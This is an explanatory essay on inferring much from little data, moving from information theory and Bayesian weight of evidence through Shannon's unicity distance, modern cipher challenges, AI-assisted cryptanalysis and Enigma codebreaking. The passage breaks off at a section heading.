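# How much can be inferred from very little data: codebreaking, intelligence and AI cases

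## What does it mean to get much from little data?

Inference from little data means drawing detailed conclusions from fragments, such as a few enciphered letters, some serial numbers or a single photograph. Codebreakers and intelligence analysts do this as part of their work, scholars of lost scripts have to, and AI systems have recently begun to do it too. The theory uses a little probability and a way of measuring information, and one Cold War case shows why both are needed.

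In August 1958 Charles Reeves, a specialist in power grids working for the CIA, brought his colleague Henry Lowenhaupt a photograph from *Ogonëk*, a Soviet picture magazine. It showed the control room of the Urals electricity network, with a diagram of the whole grid on the wall. Censors had taped over the names and the meters. The grid supplied a uranium enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk, and the CIA wanted to know how much power the plant drew, because the output of such a plant is proportional to its power. By April 1959 Reeves had estimated it at 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15 percent. In July a U-2 spy plane photographed the site, and the pictures indicated that his estimate was about 10 percent too high. *The Decryption of a Picture* (Lowenhaupt, 1967) calls this a remarkable achievement "from a censored photograph".

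It was remarkable, but the photograph was only one of many sources. By Reeves's own count, as Lowenhaupt reports it, he had also used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 4 reports by visiting delegations, 11 from returned prisoners of war and perhaps 25 local photographs. He first made progress when he recognised one long panel on the wall as representing a hydroelectric station near Perm, because a Soviet trade journal had printed a diagram of how that station's lines joined up. Estimating even roughly how much of the 1,000-megawatt figure came from the photograph, and how much from the other sources, requires a unit of measurement.

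### Thirty-three questions

Information is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) took the word from the mathematician J. W. Tukey and built a theory of information on the unit.

Suppose someone thinks of a living person, and a questioner has to find out who it is. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a projected world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026. A yes-or-no question that splits the candidates evenly, such as "Is this person younger than the median age?", eliminates half of them whatever the answer. Thirty-two such questions can distinguish 2³², or about 4.3 billion, people, which is too few. Thirty-three can distinguish about 8.6 billion, which is enough.

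Facts about real people seldom split a population in half. Learning a fact that holds for a fraction *p* of the candidates yields −log₂ *p* bits, so rarer facts yield more. In *Quantifying the information content of personal data*, Cook (2017) uses the example of tongue rolling, which he says 75 percent of people can do. A "yes" yields 0.415 bits and a "no" yields 2, for an average of 0.81. Someone asking only independent questions with that average yield would need about 41 of them.

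The digital-rights group EFF works through a more realistic case using 2007 figures, when the world had 6.6 billion people and singling one out took 32.6 bits. A birthday provides 8.51 bits, and a home in ZIP code 40203, a part of Louisville with 452 residents, provides 23.81. Together they provide 32.32 bits, slightly too few, but the person's sex adds one more, which is enough. The calculation also works without logarithms. Spreading 452 residents over 365 birthdays gives an average of about 1.2 people per day, and halving that to account for sex leaves fewer than one. How much information a fact provides also depends on what is already known. Learning that a person is a Capricorn provides 3.58 bits to someone who knows nothing else about them, 1.63 to someone who knows they were born in December, and none to someone who knows their birthday.

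This arithmetic assumes a list. Shannon's measure applies to a choice from a set of possible messages, and the questioner's 33 answers pick out one entry among 8.2 billion. If no register links the traits to names, the answers describe exactly one person but don't tell the questioner who it is. *33 Bits of Nonsense* (2011), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, makes this complaint against politicians who had begun citing the number. It argues that recognising a record as one seen before is different from knowing that it belongs to Bob. Somebody's favourite colour identifies them only if a second database links colours to people and nobody else in it likes the same one.

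That reasoning is right, but such second databases are easier to find than the think tank's example suggests. Hayes (2014) recounts in *Uniquely Me!* how, in 1997, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney matched the sex, ZIP code and birth date in nameless hospital records against voter rolls and found the records of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts. Weld confirmed that they were his. In a later study, Sweeney and two colleagues had 579 volunteers' files from a public genome project. They matched 130 of them to unique entries in voter lists, relying on those lists as much as on the three facts, and the project's administrators confirmed at least 121 of the names.

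How reliably a few facts identify someone depends on how evenly people are distributed, how complete the list is and how long it is. Hayes calculates that if Americans were spread evenly across ZIP codes and birth dates, 87 percent would have a unique combination of ZIP code, birth date and sex. An estimate from real census data is a little over 60 percent. When a register omits people, as voter rolls do, a match that looks unique is only probably unique. In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) set out to forecast how methods that identify people well in a small test can fail when used on a large population.

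### Prior odds and the weight of evidence

In the guessing game, every answer is true and eliminates people permanently. Most clues only fit one theory better than another, without ruling either out. Weighing them requires Bayes's rule, which has three parts.

The prior is the probability a reasoner gives to a theory before seeing the data. It is handiest as odds, the probability that the theory is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood, in the definition given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), is the degree to which a theory predicts the data, given the background information. Dividing the likelihood of the data if the theory is true by their likelihood if it is false gives the likelihood ratio. Then:

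new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Alan Turing explained the rule to codebreakers in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a secret wartime paper that was not available in typeset form until 2015. In his example, one man in five dies of heart failure, and two-thirds of those men die in their beds, compared with a quarter of other men. Turing admitted that these figures were hopeless. For a man who died in his bed, the prior odds of heart failure are 1 to 4, and the likelihood ratio is 2/3 divided by 1/4, or 8/3. Multiplying them gives new odds of 2 to 3. The probability of heart failure has doubled from 20 to 40 percent, but he more likely died of something else.

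Turing then added two more clues. The man's father had died of heart failure, and the man's bedroom was on the ground floor. When clues are independent their likelihood ratios multiply, and since multiplying a long string of numbers is a nuisance, Turing took logarithms so that he could add instead. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the weight of evidence. In bits, Turing's figures come out like this:

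| Clue | Frequency if heart failure | Frequency if another cause | Likelihood ratio | Weight of evidence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died in bed | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2.67 | 1.42 |
| Father died of heart failure | 2/5 | 1/6 | 2.40 | 1.26 |
| Bedroom on the ground floor | 1/2 | 1/20 | 10.00 | 3.32 |
| All three | | | 64.00 | 6.00 |

Prior odds of 1 to 4 are −2 bits. None of the three clues comes close to settling the matter alone, but together they add 6 bits. The total is +4 bits, which is odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94 percent.

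Turing measured evidence in decibans. Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, and a bit is roughly three decibans. The statistician I. J. Good joined Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. In *Weight of Evidence*, Good thought a deciban was about the smallest difference in evidence that people can perceive.

Adding the evidence from each clue is valid only if the clues are independent given the cause of death, and Turing's own example may not meet this condition. A man with a failing heart may move his bed downstairs because he can no longer manage the stairs, and a man that ill is also more likely to die in bed. The two clues then overlap, so adding both in full counts some of the evidence twice, which is the same mistake as counting both the star sign and the birthday, but harder to spot.

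The word "bit" has two meanings here. A bit of information halves a list, while a bit of evidence doubles the odds on a theory. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, points out that the same units serve for both. Before any evidence, the odds that a particular stranger is the person sought are 1 to 8.2 billion, or about −33 bits. Thirty-three bits of evidence bring those odds only to about evens, which the slogan about 33 bits leaves out. The questioner in the game can choose each question to halve the remaining possibilities, but an investigator has to take facts as they come, and in a population that size about one other person will fit 33 bits' worth of them by luck. Ten more bits would bring the odds to about a thousand to one.

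The prior can change the total as much as the clues can. Good gives the example of an accused person, whose initial probability of guilt is much lower if the court treats them as a random member of the human race than if it knows they live in the village where the crime took place. The starting point is −9 bits for a village of 500, compared with −33 bits for the whole human race. Knowing that the culprit is a local is therefore worth 24 bits, which is more than most clues provide, even though it may never be listed as evidence.

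### Three things that pass for "little data"

Sometimes there are only a few items of data, but each is strong evidence. Turing imagined three messages in an unfamiliar cipher, each with V as its 17th letter and G as its 18th. He estimated the prior probability that the cipher had a rule requiring this by multiplying the chance that a cipher would fix two consecutive letters at all (he guessed 1 in 500), the chance that they would be in this position (he guessed 1 in 15) and the chance that they would be VG (1 in 676). The result was about 1 in 5 million, or −22 bits. If the letters were random, a message would have VG in that place only once in 676 times, so each message adds 9.4 bits of evidence for a rule, and the three together add 28. These six letters raise the odds of a rule from about 1 in 5 million to about 60 to 1 in favour.

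Turing immediately called the argument "to some extent fallacious", because it compares the rule only with pure chance. VG might be the setting for that day only, or the cipher might replace each letter with another, and VG might stand for a common pair such as TH. He wrote that the possibilities are endless. Strong evidence against coincidence is therefore not enough to strongly support one particular explanation.

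In other cases there is a great deal of data, but each item is only weak evidence. Good gives the example of a die that may be loaded to show a six a third of the time instead of a sixth. Every six doubles the odds that it is loaded, which adds 1 bit of evidence, and every other result multiplies them by 4/5, which subtracts 0.32 bits. If the die is loaded, the evidence grows by an average of 0.12 bits a throw, so it takes about 84 throws to get from even odds to a thousand to one. Turing mentions products of thousands of factors in cryptographic work, and an outsider who sees only the solution can easily mistake so much routine calculation for a leap of insight.

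A reasoner who already knows a great deal can also get much from data that are few and perhaps weak. In *How to Grow a Mind*, the cognitive scientists Tenenbaum, Kemp and colleagues (2011) ask how children learn a word from a handful of examples, and answer that when a conclusion goes beyond the data, "another source of information must make up the difference". That source is background knowledge, meaning everything the reasoner knows apart from the data at hand. In one of their examples, a learner tries to work out which of 16 medical conditions cause which others. There are about 10⁴⁶ possible causal diagrams. Knowing that some conditions are diseases and the rest symptoms, and that diseases cause symptoms, leaves about 10²³. Also knowing which conditions are diseases and which are symptoms leaves 10¹⁸. If every diagram starts out equally likely, this knowledge reduces the learner's uncertainty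 from 153 bits to 60, a gain of 93 bits before examining any patients.

Narrowing the list of diagrams helps only if the true one, or one close to it, stays on the list, as Tenenbaum and colleagues point out. The main hazard of this approach is that false background knowledge narrows the list just as sharply as true knowledge, and can rule out the right answer before the data arrive.

Reeves's photograph is mostly a case of this kind. Two of the panels on the wall had five and eight dots, and he took the dots to be generators because a British delegation had visited two Urals power stations and reported five generators at one and eight at the other. He also leaned heavily on a short report of a 1948 Moscow conference about expanding power supply in the Urals, which he treated as a blueprint for serving the atomic plants. This was a risky assumption, and it worked, but nothing in the photograph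 guaranteed that it would.

### What to ask of each case

A story about a brilliant inference usually gives the scrap of data and the answer. To judge the inference, a reader needs to know what the solver observed, what the solver already knew about the target's world, and how the answer was checked.

Reeves had a censored picture and later a second print of it, cropped a little higher, from which he inferred a substation that the first print had cut off. He also had his file, and he knew how such a control room worked because he had run one for Boston Edison. Late in 1958 a Soviet anniversary book mentioned generator number 9 at a plant where he had counted nine dots. That was encouraging, but he also used the book to trace a missing power line, so its agreement with his finished diagram is weaker evidence than it seems. The U-2 pictures are a better, independent check, because they arrived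 after he had committed himself to a number and would probably have looked different if he had been badly wrong. However, cloud hid the plutonium site at Kyshtym on the day of the flight, so the pictures could not test his figure of 150 megawatts for the reactor there. Lowenhaupt remarks that intelligence officers seldom get such confirmation, short of a catastrophe.

The cases begin with ciphers. The predictability of ordinary language, called its redundancy, determines how much enciphered text is needed to fix the key, an amount called the unicity distance. Later cases cover cipher machines, tank production, radio traffic, electronics that leak information, photographs, anonymous writing and lost scripts. Some of the cases are failures, in which the reasoning seemed just as convincing to the people doing it. Together, the cases bear on a claim sometimes made about superintelligent AI, that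 a good enough reasoner could manage with almost no data.

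## How much ciphertext is enough to determine a key?

A cipher uses a secret key to turn a readable message, the plaintext, into ciphertext. In simple substitution, the cipher of newspaper puzzles, the key is a scrambled alphabet that gives the replacement for each letter. Someone who intercepts only XYZ in this cipher learns very little, because it could stand for CAT, DOG or any other word of three different letters. With a whole page, they can usually read the message, because beyond a certain length only one reading fits the ciphertext.

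Shannon worked out roughly how much ciphertext is enough to determine a key. His measure of information grew out of this problem, according to Diffie (2015) in *Preface to Claude Shannon's A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography*. Shannon's confidential 1945 report contains much of his famous 1948 paper and everything in his 1949 paper on ciphers, *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*.

### Counting the wrong keys

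The argument uses two quantities. The first is the key entropy, H(K), which is the number of bits needed to identify the key. If all keys are equally likely, H(K) is the base-2 logarithm of the number of keys. A simple substitution cipher has one key for each ordering of the alphabet, which makes 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, keys, so H(K) is 88.4 bits.

The redundancy, D, is the predictable part of the language in bits per letter. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent, each would carry log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits. The usual estimate for English text is only 1.5 bits, because a reader can often guess the next letter, such as a U after a Q. D is therefore about 4.7 − 1.5 = 3.2.

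Now suppose a codebreaker tries every key on a ciphertext of *n* letters.

1. There are 2^(4.7*n*) possible strings of *n* letters, and about 2^(1.5*n*) of them are sensible English. A random string is therefore sensible with probability 2^(−3.2*n*), or 2^(−*n*D).
2. A wrong key turns the ciphertext into something close to a random string. This is an idealisation, which Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, calls the random cipher.
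3. There are 2^H(K) keys, so the expected number of wrong keys that give sensible English is about 2^(H(K) − *n*D).

A wrong key that gives sensible text is a spurious key. Each extra letter of ciphertext divides their expected number by about nine. The number reaches one when *n*D equals H(K), and that length is the unicity distance:

U = H(K) / D = 88.4 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters

The formula gives about 22 million spurious keys at 20 letters and 0.4 at 28. At 40 letters, the chance of even one is about 1 in 850 billion. Shannon concluded that a claimed solution is trustworthy if the text is considerably longer than the unicity distance, and highly suspicious if it is about the same length or shorter. He was thinking of people who claimed to find Francis Bacon's hidden signature in Shakespeare.

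These are counts of keys, though, and many keys can give the same reading. ATTACK AT DAWN contains only seven different letters, so the other 19 can fill the remaining places in the scrambled alphabet in any order without changing the message. A typical 20-letter message leaves about 14 letters unused, so the correct reading alone has about 14!, or 87 billion, keys. That is far more than the 22 million the formula gives for all spurious keys, so the idealisation in step 2 is plainly wrong for short messages.

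Shannon knew this, and corrected for it by counting only the part of the key that a message of a given length would use. He got a unicity distance of about 27 letters, using a redundancy of 2.3 bits per letter. Without his correction, that redundancy would give 38 letters. (His paper's introduction says 30 because of a slip in the logarithm of 26!, which Diffie points out.) The modern calculation gives 28 because it leaves out the correction but uses a higher redundancy, and the two differences nearly cancel. Stinson's textbook *Cryptography* (1995) assumes slightly more redundancy still and gets 25.

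Experience supports a figure close to this. Shannon reports that a 30-letter cryptogram nearly always has a unique solution, while a 20-letter one usually has several that are easy to find.

### When the key is as long as the message

The formula also shows why the one-time pad is unbreakable. Its key is a random string of letters as long as the message, and the sender uses it only once. H(K) therefore grows by 4.7 bits with every letter, while the total redundancy grows by only 3.2 bits. The expected number of spurious keys is 2^(4.7*n* − 3.2*n*), or 2^(1.5*n*), which increases with the length of the message, so there is no unicity distance.

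With a one-time pad, there is one key that decrypts the ciphertext to each possible message of the same length. A 12-letter ciphertext that one key turns into ATTACK AT DAWN becomes RETREAT AT SIX under another, and both keys are equally likely. Shannon called this perfect secrecy. After intercepting the ciphertext, the enemy should give every message the probability it had before, even if they have unlimited intelligence and computing power.

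The key has to be random. If the sender copies it out of a book, it carries only about 1.5 bits per letter, which the message's redundancy easily exceeds, so the message is in principle recoverable. On 1 February, the cipher-history blog Cryptiana (2026) posted such a cipher as a challenge, because its author had heard they were solvable but was not convinced. Matthew Brown solved it within a week by using a dictionary of long words to find likely fragments and then extending them by hand. This works because a correct guess at a word of the message exposes a stretch of the key, which should also be English.

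A sender with a short key can still increase the unicity distance by reducing the message's redundancy. Shannon suggested deleting the vowels before enciphering, which he thought would multiply the distance by three or four.

### Short ciphers in practice

Klaus Schmeh, who runs a blog about historical ciphers, has tested the lower limit with a series of challenges in the Playfair cipher, which replaces letters in pairs using a 5 × 5 square. In 1977 Cipher Deavours estimated the Playfair's unicity distance in English as 22.69 letters. Solvers broke Schmeh's challenges of 50, 40, 30, 28 and 26 letters between 2018 and 2019, the first of them on the day he posted it, but then got stuck on the challenges of 24 and 22 letters.

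In *New records for Playfair solutions* (2025), Bean and Helm describe how they got further. They had too many plausible readings to choose from. They scored about 4 billion candidates for the 24-letter message and 1.8 billion for the 22-letter one, and the best-scoring ones included "gifts bestowed to her family" and "would everyone care for it", both of which they also found on the web. They eventually used a 6-terabyte language model, a table of how often sequences of up to five words occur in billions of web pages, and sent Schmeh the million highest-scoring readings for each message. He replied that the right answer was in the model's top 2,000 for the 24-letter message and top 5,000 for the 22-letter one, and that both messages might be relevant for a spy. After a long search by eye, they settled on FIND DEAD DROPS BELOW BRIDGE and MONEY IS HIDDEN BEHIND HUT.

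Picking one reading out of 2,000 takes 11 bits, and one out of 5,000 takes a little over 12. The solvers got those bits from Schmeh's hints and their own sense of what a man who sets spy puzzles would write, not from the ciphertext and the model. Schmeh was also the only person who could check the answers, so the check was less independent than it would have been had they worked without his help.

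The 24-letter message was longer than Deavours's unicity distance, but it still had no identifiable solution. Bean and Helm attribute this to the missing articles. "Find the dead drops below the bridge" would have scored very well. A unicity distance is an average over ordinary text, and Schmeh had removed the most predictable words, and with them much of the redundancy. The 26-letter WAIT FOR FURTHER INSTRUCTIONS ranked first in every model they tried that used sequences of six or more letters.

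General bigram substitution, a cipher with a much bigger key, shows how a solution can be partly determined. It replaces each of the 676 possible letter pairs with another pair, chosen at random. The simple formula gives a key entropy of about 5,390 bits and a unicity distance of nearly 1,700 letters. In *Solving a 750-Letter General Bigram Substitution Challenge* (2025), Dunin, Van Eycke and colleagues report a solution from less than half that length. This was possible because a 750-letter message has only 375 pairs, many of them repeated, and so uses only a fraction of the key.

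Before reaching the correct solution, their program produced several convincing false ones. One began "At the festival of the bulls" and scored nearly as well as the correct one. Louie Helm, who also worked on the Playfair challenges, spent a day trying to extend it. Even in the final version, the name "Peter Ide" could have been "Peak Code", because the pairs that spell it occur too rarely elsewhere to show which is right. Schmeh confirmed the solution as a whole. A 600-letter successor, posted in 2020, was still unsolved in 2025.

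### Redundancy depends on the reader

D measures how well a particular reader can predict English. For someone who doesn't know the language, every string of letters is equally plausible, so D is zero and no amount of ciphertext is enough to determine the key. Shannon similarly thought that any prior probabilities for intercepted messages between Martian invaders would be too uncertain to mean anything. He was less concerned about ordinary cases, because only extreme errors in the priors make much difference to the result.

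The redundancy D is higher for a reader who predicts text better. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) uses a language model to estimate entropy at about 1 bit per character, which would reduce the unicity distance of simple substitution from 28 letters to 24. Shannon thought that predictions stop improving after about 100 characters of context, but Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found in *Large language models and the entropy of English* that language models' predictions keep improving slightly up to about 10,000. A 24-letter cryptogram is too short to provide that context, but a codebreaker who has read the sender's earlier correspondence can use it as context.

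In *Revisiting Unicity Distance*, Lin (2024) tested an extreme case in which the attacker knows that the message is a passage from one of six novels, including *Moby Dick* and *Pride and Prejudice*. Simple substitution preserves the pattern of repeated letters, so a passage is identifiable if no other passage has the same pattern. Of the 2.8 million different 18-letter passages in the six books, 99.2 percent are identifiable, whereas Shannon had found 20 letters too few for a unique solution.

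Lin explains that the classical formula counts keys, while the attacker only wants the message. At 18 letters, even a perfectly identified passage leaves at least 8!, or 40,320, possible keys. Lin is right, but the attacker's list of books also matters a great deal. At 1.5 bits per letter, English has about 134 million sensible texts of 18 letters, 48 times as many as the novels contain. If rivals became more common in the same proportion, roughly a third of the passages would have one.

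Better prediction can lower the unicity distance of simple substitution only to about 19 letters under Lin's formula, because a letter can have at most 4.7 bits of redundancy and 88.4 / 4.7 is about 19. At that limit, a reader could predict the whole message without intercepting any of it.

### The fourth passage of Kryptos

In 1990 the artist Jim Sanborn installed *Kryptos*, a copper sculpture with four enciphered passages, at CIA headquarters. People solved three of them within a decade. The fourth, K4, is 97 letters long, and Paradigm's *About Kryptos* describes it as unsolved after 35 years and thousands of attempts. Sanborn has revealed 24 of its letters, including the words "Berlin", "clock" and "northeast".

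Ninety-seven letters of English contain about 310 bits of redundancy, and the disclosed letters add another 36. That would be enough to determine nearly four scrambled alphabets, but only Sanborn and his confidants know what kind of cipher he used. Shannon handled an unknown cipher by treating the choice of system as part of the key, with a probability for each system. This works for a choice between three standard types, but an artist can invent any system, and then H(K) has no clear value. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether K4 has a unique solution that people have failed to find, or is too short to have one.

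Two journalists, Jarett Kobek and Richard Byrne, got the answer another way, from papers that Sanborn had given to the Smithsonian Institution. Il Post's *Ora è una società di criptovalute a custodire la soluzione* (2026) reports that they found scraps of paper he had once used to show CIA officials that his messages contained nothing improper. They pieced the text together and emailed it to Sanborn on 3 September 2025. The Smithsonian withdrew the papers, and neither journalist has published the text. Sanborn was already planning to auction the solution, and according to PuzzCulture it sold on 20 November for $962,500, about twice the upper estimate.

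The buyer was Paradigm, a Californian investment firm. Since June 2026 it has let anyone submit a guess for a dollar. As of that month nobody had solved K4 by cryptanalysis, and no report of a solution has appeared since.

Paradigm (2026) checks guesses without knowing the answer. Sanborn typed his solution into a computer, which applied a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. The firm kept the result and deleted the text. A guess is right if the same function gives the same result. The stored result almost certainly fits only one sensible text of 97 letters, so in Shannon's sense it determines the answer. But the only known way to recover the answer from it is to keep guessing, and the dollar fee makes that expensive.

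### Determined but not findable

Unicity distance assumes a codebreaker with unlimited time. Shannon treated the work needed to find the solution as a separate quantity, which he called the work characteristic. Trying every key of a simple substitution cipher, at a million a second, would take trillions of years. People still solve these ciphers quickly because they can test part of a key at a time. In a 200-letter message, counting how often each letter occurs removes about 40 of the 88 bits of uncertainty about the key. If every test could halve the number of remaining keys, 88 tests would be enough. Much of the work on Enigma, the German cipher machine, went into finding such partial tests, and designers of good ciphers try to make them impossible.

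In public-key cryptography, the owner publishes one key, which anyone can use to encipher a message or check a signature, and keeps a matching private key secret. The public key determines the private one, so an attacker needs no ciphertext, and only the difficulty of the calculation protects the private key. In RSA, a widely used system, the public key contains a large number that is the product of two primes, and anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key.

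That difficulty can fall without any new data. PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had helped to factor a challenge number 896 binary digits long. The number had been public for years and, in Shannon's sense, had always determined its factors. RSA keys in everyday use typically have 2,048 binary digits or more, which makes them far harder to factor. According to Newsroom America's summary of an *MIT Technology Review* report, rumours spread in late November that AI labs had a factoring breakthrough that would threaten RSA itself, but there was little evidence.

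HAWK shows how an insight can do more than brute computing power. It was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, reduces the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to its square root, 2⁶⁴. The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

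An attack can also be a real advance without making it practical to recover a key. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Found a Theoretical Way to Crack Certain Advanced Encryption Systems* (Hashemi, 2026) describes an algorithm that can in principle break some little-used systems designed for the quantum era, but running it would take a supercomputer more powerful than any that exists.

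## How were Enigma messages read from guessed phrases and operators' habits?

The German army's Enigma cipher machine had about 159 quintillion possible daily keys, according to *MVUEH* (2026), a case study of one solved message. That is 67 bits, fewer than the 88 bits of a newspaper substitution puzzle. If German is about as redundant as English, 21 letters of ciphertext should be enough to determine the key, and most messages were much longer. Enigma was still hard to break because it changed its alphabet with every letter, which made counting letters almost useless, and because one wrong rotor setting could turn a whole message into gibberish. Codebreakers found ways to test part of the key at a time, using phrases they could guess and the habits of operators who were supposed to choose letters at random.

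### The daily key

An Enigma looked something like a typewriter with a board of lamps instead of paper. According to Copeland's *Enigma*, pressing a key sent current through a plugboard and three rotors to a reflector, which returned it by a different route to light one of the lamps. The right-hand rotor moved one place with every keypress and sometimes moved its neighbour too, so pressing O repeatedly might light Q, M, P and W in turn.

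Printed tables gave the operators three settings for each day:

| Setting | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Which three of the five rotors to use, and in what order | 60 | 5.9 |
| The position of the ring on each rotor | 17,576 | 14.1 |
| Which ten pairs of letters to swap at the plugboard | about 151 trillion | 47.1 |
| The daily key | about 159 quintillion | 67.1 |

The ring was marked with the alphabet and fitted round the rotor like a tyre. One of its letters showed through a window in the lid, and moving the ring around the rotor changed which wiring position that letter stood for.

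Each message also needed its own starting position. From May 1940, army and air force operators generally chose two groups of three letters. They sent one group openly, turned the rotors to it, and enciphered the other, which was the real starting position. The header of the case study's message contains the groups GTA and KCI. A receiver with the right daily key turned his rotors to GTA, typed KCI and got RWD. He then turned the rotors to RWD and typed the rest of the message.

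The reflector had two side effects. It made enciphering and deciphering the same operation, so if O turned into Q at some setting, Q turned into O at the same setting. It also meant that no letter could turn into itself.

### Sliding a phrase along a message

A crib is plaintext that a codebreaker guesses lies behind a known stretch of ciphertext. Crypto Cellar Research's *German Army Enigma Messages* prints the 86-letter ciphertext of a message that an SS supply unit sent on 28 August 1941, along with its plaintext. The message reports that columns have set off by way of Staraya Russa, a Russian town. Operators often sent an important name twice and used X as a full stop, so someone who knew that the division's supplies went through the town might have tried STARAJARUSSAXSTARAJARUSSA as a crib.

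Those 25 letters fit at 62 places in the message. At 36 of these, at least one letter lines up with the same letter in the ciphertext, which is impossible because Enigma never encrypted a letter as itself. That leaves 26 places, one of them correct. A crib containing the name only once would have left 53 of 75 places.

A wrong place survives this test if each letter of the crib happens to miss its twin. For a crib of *L* letters the chance of that is about (25/26)^*L*, which is 68 percent for 10 letters, 46 percent for 20 and 31 percent for 30. The test therefore seldom located a crib by itself, and phrases that always came at the start or end of a message were worth far more. Here is the name in its correct place, the first time it occurs:

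| Place in message | 33 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 37 | 38 | 39 | 40 | 41 | 42 | 43 | 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext | P | M | M | L | F | M | Y | Z | M | A | G | J |
| Crib | S | T | A | R | A | J | A | R | U | S | S | A |

### Getting round the plugboard

The plugboard accounts for 47 of the 67 bits, and in 1939 Alan Turing found a way to test the rotors without knowing the plugboard settings. In the table, place 35 links A with M, place 38 links M with J, and place 44 links J back to A, forming a loop. Codebreakers called a diagram of all the links in a crib a menu.

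Suppose the plugboard swaps A with some unknown partner.

1. At place 35, the rotors must turn A's partner into M's partner.
2. At place 38, they must turn M's partner into J's partner.
3. At place 44, they must turn J's partner back into A's partner.

So a codebreaker can join three sets of rotors end to end, with no plugboards, and feed in a letter. If the rotors are set correctly and the letter is A's partner, the same letter comes out. With the wrong settings, this happens by chance about once in 26 tries.

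One loop is useless, because there are 26 possible partners for A and on average one passes by chance at every wrong setting. Each additional loop divides the number of false results by 26. With three loops, about one wrong setting in 676 passes, or 26 of the 17,576 positions for each rotor order, and clerks could check those by hand. This agrees with Copeland's remark that Turing's method generally needed at least three. Repeating a name therefore helped the enemy. STARAJARUSSA written once contains one loop, but written twice it contains seven, because many of the same letters recur. Seven loops would leave less than one false result across all 60 rotor orders.

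A machine called the bombe did the searching. It took its name and some of its principles from a Polish predecessor. The mature version held 36 replica Enigmas, which electric motors drove through every rotor position. Harold Keen, an engineer at the British Tabulating Machine Company, turned Turing's logical design into hardware. The first bombe reached Bletchley Park in March 1940.

Gordon Welchman, another Bletchley codebreaker, added the diagonal board, which made use of the plugboard's two-way swaps. Suppose a guess about A implies that M's partner is T. Then T's partner must be M. At place 34 the crib links T with M, so the rotors have to turn M into T. If they produce Q instead, M would need both T and Q as partners, which is impossible, so the guess about A must be wrong.

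The improved bombe tested all 26 guesses about A's partner together. It fed each contradictory letter back in as a new guess, and at a wrong rotor setting the current usually spread to all 26 letters, which meant that every possible partner led to a contradiction. At the correct setting the current usually reached either one letter or 25, and the single letter it reached or missed was A's partner. The bombe stopped whenever the current didn't reach every letter. It had to search about a million rotor settings, which is 20 bits of searching rather than 67.

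Welchman's board let codebreakers use cribs with one or two loops, and even some with none if they were long enough. The crib and the guess about when the middle rotor moved still had to be right. The right-hand rotor turns the middle one at least once every 26 letters, so a crib as long as the doubled name would need a separate run for each place where the middle rotor might have moved. The clerks tested every stop by typing more of the message into a replica machine. If the output looked like German with some wrong letters, the rotors were right, and the clerks could work out the remaining plugboard pairs from the wrong letters.

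### Lazy, hurried and sentimental operators

Before Bletchley had a working bombe, John Herivel, a young codebreaker there, tried to imagine a German operator starting his day. Herivel tells the story in NOVA's *Mind of a Codebreaker*. The operator had to set the three rings and then choose a starting position for his first message. If he adjusted the rings with the rotors already in the machine, the letters in the windows would be at or near the day's ring setting when he shut the lid. He was supposed to spin the rotors next, but a tired or frightened man might just send the letters he could see.

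One such operator would prove nothing, but several using the same daily key would send similar letters. Herivel suggested collecting the openly sent group from each operator's first message and looking for a cluster. He hoped this would reduce the 17,576 possible ring settings to 20 or 30, a gain of between 9 and 10 bits. His colleagues thought the idea brilliant and tested it every day for about two months, without success. In May 1940 Germany attacked in the west, and the operators came under enough pressure to behave as Herivel had guessed. On a night shift, David Rees noticed several groups close together, tried the possibilities, and by eight in the morning had broken Red, the main air force key.

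Operators also chose starting positions that were easy to remember. Codebreakers at Bletchley called these *cillies*, after a girlfriend whose name one operator kept using. Others used obscenities. Crypto Cellar Research's *German Army Enigma Keys* lists eight message parts sent on one key on 10 July 1941. Six of their starting positions are runs of neighbouring letters on the keyboard: ERT, GHJ, VBN, VFR, TGB and WER.

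A second bad habit made the first one easier to exploit. The rotors stood at VDJ when message 167 ended that day, and the header of message 168 begins with VDJ, so the operator had evidently left them there. Message 167 had moved the rotors 48 places. An eavesdropper who knew its length could count back from VDJ to VBN or VCN, depending on where the middle rotor had turned, and only VBN is a run of adjacent keyboard keys. Message 167's header contained the enciphered form of VBN, so the eavesdropper now had three letters of plaintext with matching ciphertext. A few of these from the same day could make a menu for the bombe.

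Operators sometimes chose starting positions for the parts of a message that together spelled a phrase. *The History of Hut 6*, the official account of the section that attacked army and air force Enigma, records a five-part message of 30 December 1942 whose starting positions were PRO, SIT, NEU, JAH and RXY. The first four and the R of the fifth spell *Prosit Neujahr*, or "Happy New Year".

Lever got her best crib from an Enigma message that did not contain a single L. A 200-letter message has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of containing no L, although about one such message in a hundred will lack some letter or other. She guessed that the operator had been told to send a dummy message, and had lit a cigarette and pressed L all the way through. That gave her the plaintext of the entire message.

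### Scoring a faint resemblance

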